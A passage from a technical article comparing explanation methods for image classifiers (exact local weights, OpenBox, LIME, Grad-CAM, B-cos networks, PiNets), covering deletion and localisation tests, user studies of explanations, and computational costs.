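If a ranking of features is right, changing the highest-ranked ones should change the prediction a lot. Chu and colleagues set the pixels with the largest weights to zero and recorded the change in probability and the number of images that changed class. Zeroing the pixels chosen by OpenBox had more effect on both measures than zeroing those chosen by LIME. The gap was larger for boots and bags, where most probabilities were almost exactly 0 or 1, so LIME had little variation to fit.

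This test used the networks trained with sparse, non-negative weights. In the boots-and-bags network, nearly all the training images share one polytope, so the network is close to a single linear classifier on real images. Exact local weights are more likely to predict the effect of a large change in such a network than in one with many small polytopes.

Cong and colleagues repeated the test on their larger networks with 1,000 images per dataset. They changed up to 200 of the 784 pixels in each image, setting those with positive weights to 0 and those with negative weights to 1. OpenAPI did best most of the time, and LIME did worse than most of the gradient methods. Saliency came last, partly because it takes the absolute value of each gradient, which removes the sign that determines whether a pixel is set to 0 or 1.

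Removal tests can also favour LIME. At (0.8, 0.6) in the small network, the exact contribution of x₁ is −0.8, so removing x₁ should raise the score from 0.7 to 1.5. Instead, the score falls to 0.5 because both hidden units switch off. With default proximity weights, LIME's coefficients were about 0.2 and 2.6, almost exactly the drops in score when x₁ and x₂, respectively, are set to zero. They match because LIME's samples include both deletions.

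A deletion score therefore measures the effect of one kind of large change. It favours methods that sample the same change, and favours exact weights only if the network stays nearly linear between the original and altered inputs. Images with many deleted pixels can also look unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the image is unusual rather than because important features are missing.

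### Finding the object

Localisation tests compare a map with the known position of an object. Lobet and Chiaromonte tested how well PiNets and Grad-CAM found triangles in synthetic images. They trained 30 networks of each kind, each on a new set of 1,000 images, of which they kept 200 for validation. The Grad-CAM networks had the same architecture as the PiNets' encoders. They scored the maps by taking the average share of triangle pixels detected and multiplying it by the average share of other pixels left dark.

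Without further processing, even a simple PiNet with a suitable decoder tended to score higher than Grad-CAM. The researchers then converted each map to black and white at the threshold that gave the best score on the test set. After this step, the default PiNets scored slightly lower than Grad-CAM, and they needed the feedback penalty or averaging over ten networks to score about the same. The PiNets trained with 25 correct maps were nearly perfect, but Grad-CAM used no correct maps.

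The difference between the two results comes partly from the scoring. Suppose a map has the value 0.6 on a triangle and 0.1 everywhere else. Its score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, but thresholding the map at 0.5 raises the score to 1. The unprocessed score favours maps with values close to 0 or 1. The PiNets' decoder ended in a sigmoid, which can easily learn to produce such values during training, whereas Grad-CAM has no training step. However, choosing the best threshold requires correct maps for the test images, which people seldom have.

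Lobet and Chiaromonte also multiplied each image by its map and classified the result. Accuracy fell least for the averaged PiNets. This test is more informative about whether the highlighted pixels are sufficient for the prediction, though a masked image is again an unusual input.

For photographs, Böhle and colleagues used a grid pointing game. They joined nine images of different classes into a 3 × 3 grid and measured the share of positive attribution for each class that fell in the correct cell. A map that spread its attribution evenly would score one ninth. On 500 such grids, the built-in explanations of B-cos networks scored close to the maximum and beat Grad-CAM, LIME and five other post-hoc methods applied to the same networks. No post-hoc method did better on the ordinary versions of the networks either.

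One of those five methods was Input×Gradient, so the exact contributions of ordinary ReLU networks also scored lower than the B-cos explanations. Böhle and colleagues found the same pattern in their own design. With B = 1, their network is piecewise linear and its contributions add up exactly to the logit. Raising B improved localisation without making the explanations more exact. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.5% with B = 1 and 92.4% with B = 2.5. Exactness therefore does not guarantee that a map will highlight the object, and the training that aligns the weights with the input seems to matter more.

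Some of the advantage may come from training that suits the test. In their longer 2023 paper, Böhle and colleagues explain that they chose the loss so that the network would rely on positive evidence for the correct class instead of evidence against the others. On ImageNet, they also adjusted the training labels to bring the other classes' logits close to zero. The grid test counts only positive attribution, one class at a time. Ordinary softmax training doesn't push logits into this form, so comparing differences between logits would be fairer to softmax networks.

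A grid test also assumes that the network classifies each cell using only that cell's contents. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) notes that this isn't guaranteed, and that the test may fail when cells contain similar-looking features. If part of a wolf raises the score for "husky", a correct map should highlight the wolf, but it will lose points for doing so. The paper proposes controlling the flow of information so that the network has to classify each cell independently.

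Even then, the test would measure localisation, which some papers treat as faithfulness. *Towards Explaining Hypercomplex Neural Networks* (2024) applies a 2 × 2 version of the test to a variant of B-cos networks and describes the built-in explanations as much more faithful than two post-hoc methods. But the built-in explanations reproduce the logits by construction, so the higher score shows only that they also fall in the expected place.

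Small scoring rules can also affect the results. In a simpler pointing game, a method scores a hit if the highest point of its map lies on the object. When several pixels tie for highest, a widely used software package counts a hit if any of them is on the object. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so hundreds or thousands may tie, and only one has to be on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead picked one of the tied pixels at random, and LIME lost most of its advantage.

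### What people do with explanations

A local linear classifier is useful only if people can use linear models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used two or eight features. Some could see the model's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions.

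People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than others, and seeing the coefficients made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them. This is discouraging for exact rewriting, because one linear model with a few familiar features is the easiest case. Someone reading a ReLU network must also know where each formula applies, and may have to consider 35 features, as in the FICO credit data.

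Explanations built into a model can mislead people too. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method, and three image classifiers with built-in explanations on nearly 1,000 people. Both kinds of explanation led people to trust wrong predictions, and neither helped them reliably tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Two of the classifiers compare parts of an image with learned prototypes, but their similarity scores differed from people's judgments of which parts were similar.

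*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) measured understanding instead of trust. About 1,150 participants studied a classifier's predictions, with or without attribution maps, and then tried to predict its output for new images. Maps helped when a classifier relied on the background to distinguish huskies from wolves, and some helped with a leaf classification task. No method helped on a harder task with ImageNet photographs. Scores on automatic faithfulness tests also poorly predicted how useful a method was to people, so a method that scores best on a deletion test may not help anyone understand a network.

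People often want explanations to find out whether a network relies on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to depend on such signals and checked whether post-hoc methods revealed it. The methods helped little when users did not already know what to look for, especially if the signal was a blurred background rather than a visible mark. Exact pixel weights would probably have a similar weakness, because blur is a relation among many pixels. No single weight represents it, so a reader would have to guess what the pattern of weights meant.

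*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a user study that comes closer to testing exact weights. In the study, 65 graduate students saw plain gradient maps for 20 images, with maps from three differently trained networks for each image. For a network made only of piecewise-linear layers, these maps show the exact local weights. The students rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They did not have to predict the network's behavior, so the ratings measure how convincing the maps are, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

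None of these studies gave people a polytope's inequalities or a list of local classifiers, and no published user study seems to have done so. The evidence that such explanations are readable comes from their developers. Chu and colleagues drew the weights of the inequalities that bound their polytopes and judged them easy to understand. In the boots-and-bags network with constrained weights, all but two of the inequalities they list for the main polytope are redundant. The weights of one remaining inequality resemble a boot and those of the other a bag, and they say this is why the polytope contains both. But this polytope contains almost all the training images, so a reader can learn little about any one image from the inequalities.

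The researchers also used the local weights to explain mistakes. The network misclassified one coat with a scattered mosaic pattern as a pullover because the pattern overlapped more with the pullover's weights. The arithmetic behind this explanation is exact, but the researchers chose the examples and knew the answers. A better test would be to give other people the weights and inequalities and have them predict the network's output for a changed image, as Colin and colleagues did with attribution maps.

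### What each explanation costs

Listing all the polytopes of a network can take impractically long, but explaining one prediction exactly is quick. The published OpenBox algorithm handles only the polytopes that contain its input data, although Barua and colleagues list it as computationally demanding, saying that it enumerates every region. Computing the exact weights of a class for a single input takes one backward pass, much less computation than SmoothGrad or LIME needs.

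| Explanation | Access needed | Computing for one prediction | New training | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact local weights | Network weights | One backward pass per class | No | Piecewise-linear networks |
| OpenAPI | Precise class probabilities | More than 8,000 queries for a 784-pixel image | No | Piecewise-linear models |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | About 50 backward passes | No | Models with useful gradients |
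| Grad-CAM | Late feature maps and gradients | One forward and one partial backward pass | No | Mainly convolutional networks |
| LIME | Outputs | Often about 1,000 runs of the model | No | Any classifier |
| B-cos explanation | Network weights | One backward pass per class, with fixed scaling factors | Yes | Networks converted to B-cos |
| PiNet coefficients | Network outputs and coefficients | None beyond the prediction | Yes | Networks with a PiNet decoder |

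OpenAPI becomes impractical for larger images. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so each round would require more than 150,000 queries and solving a system of equations with about 23 billion coefficients. The arithmetic needed to solve such a system grows with the cube of the number of inputs, so each round would need about seven million times as much as for a 784-pixel image.

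Built-in explanations take little computation to produce, but the network must first be trained. In their first paper, Böhle and colleagues report that B-cos networks took up to 60% more time to train and run than ordinary networks of the same size, though they expected better software to reduce this. In the second, they trained most of their convolutional networks for 90 passes through the data and some for 600. Lobet and Chiaromonte reduced the training needed in their flood-mapping experiment by keeping a pretrained encoder fixed and training only the decoder.

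A new network may also behave differently from the one it replaces, even if its accuracy is similar. A bank that must explain last year's loan decisions therefore cannot use a B-cos network or a PiNet trained this year. If the bank kept the old network's parameters and that network is piecewise linear, it can compute the exact weights behind those decisions. If the old model has smooth units or the bank can only query it, the bank can still use LIME, though the explanations will depend on the samples and settings.
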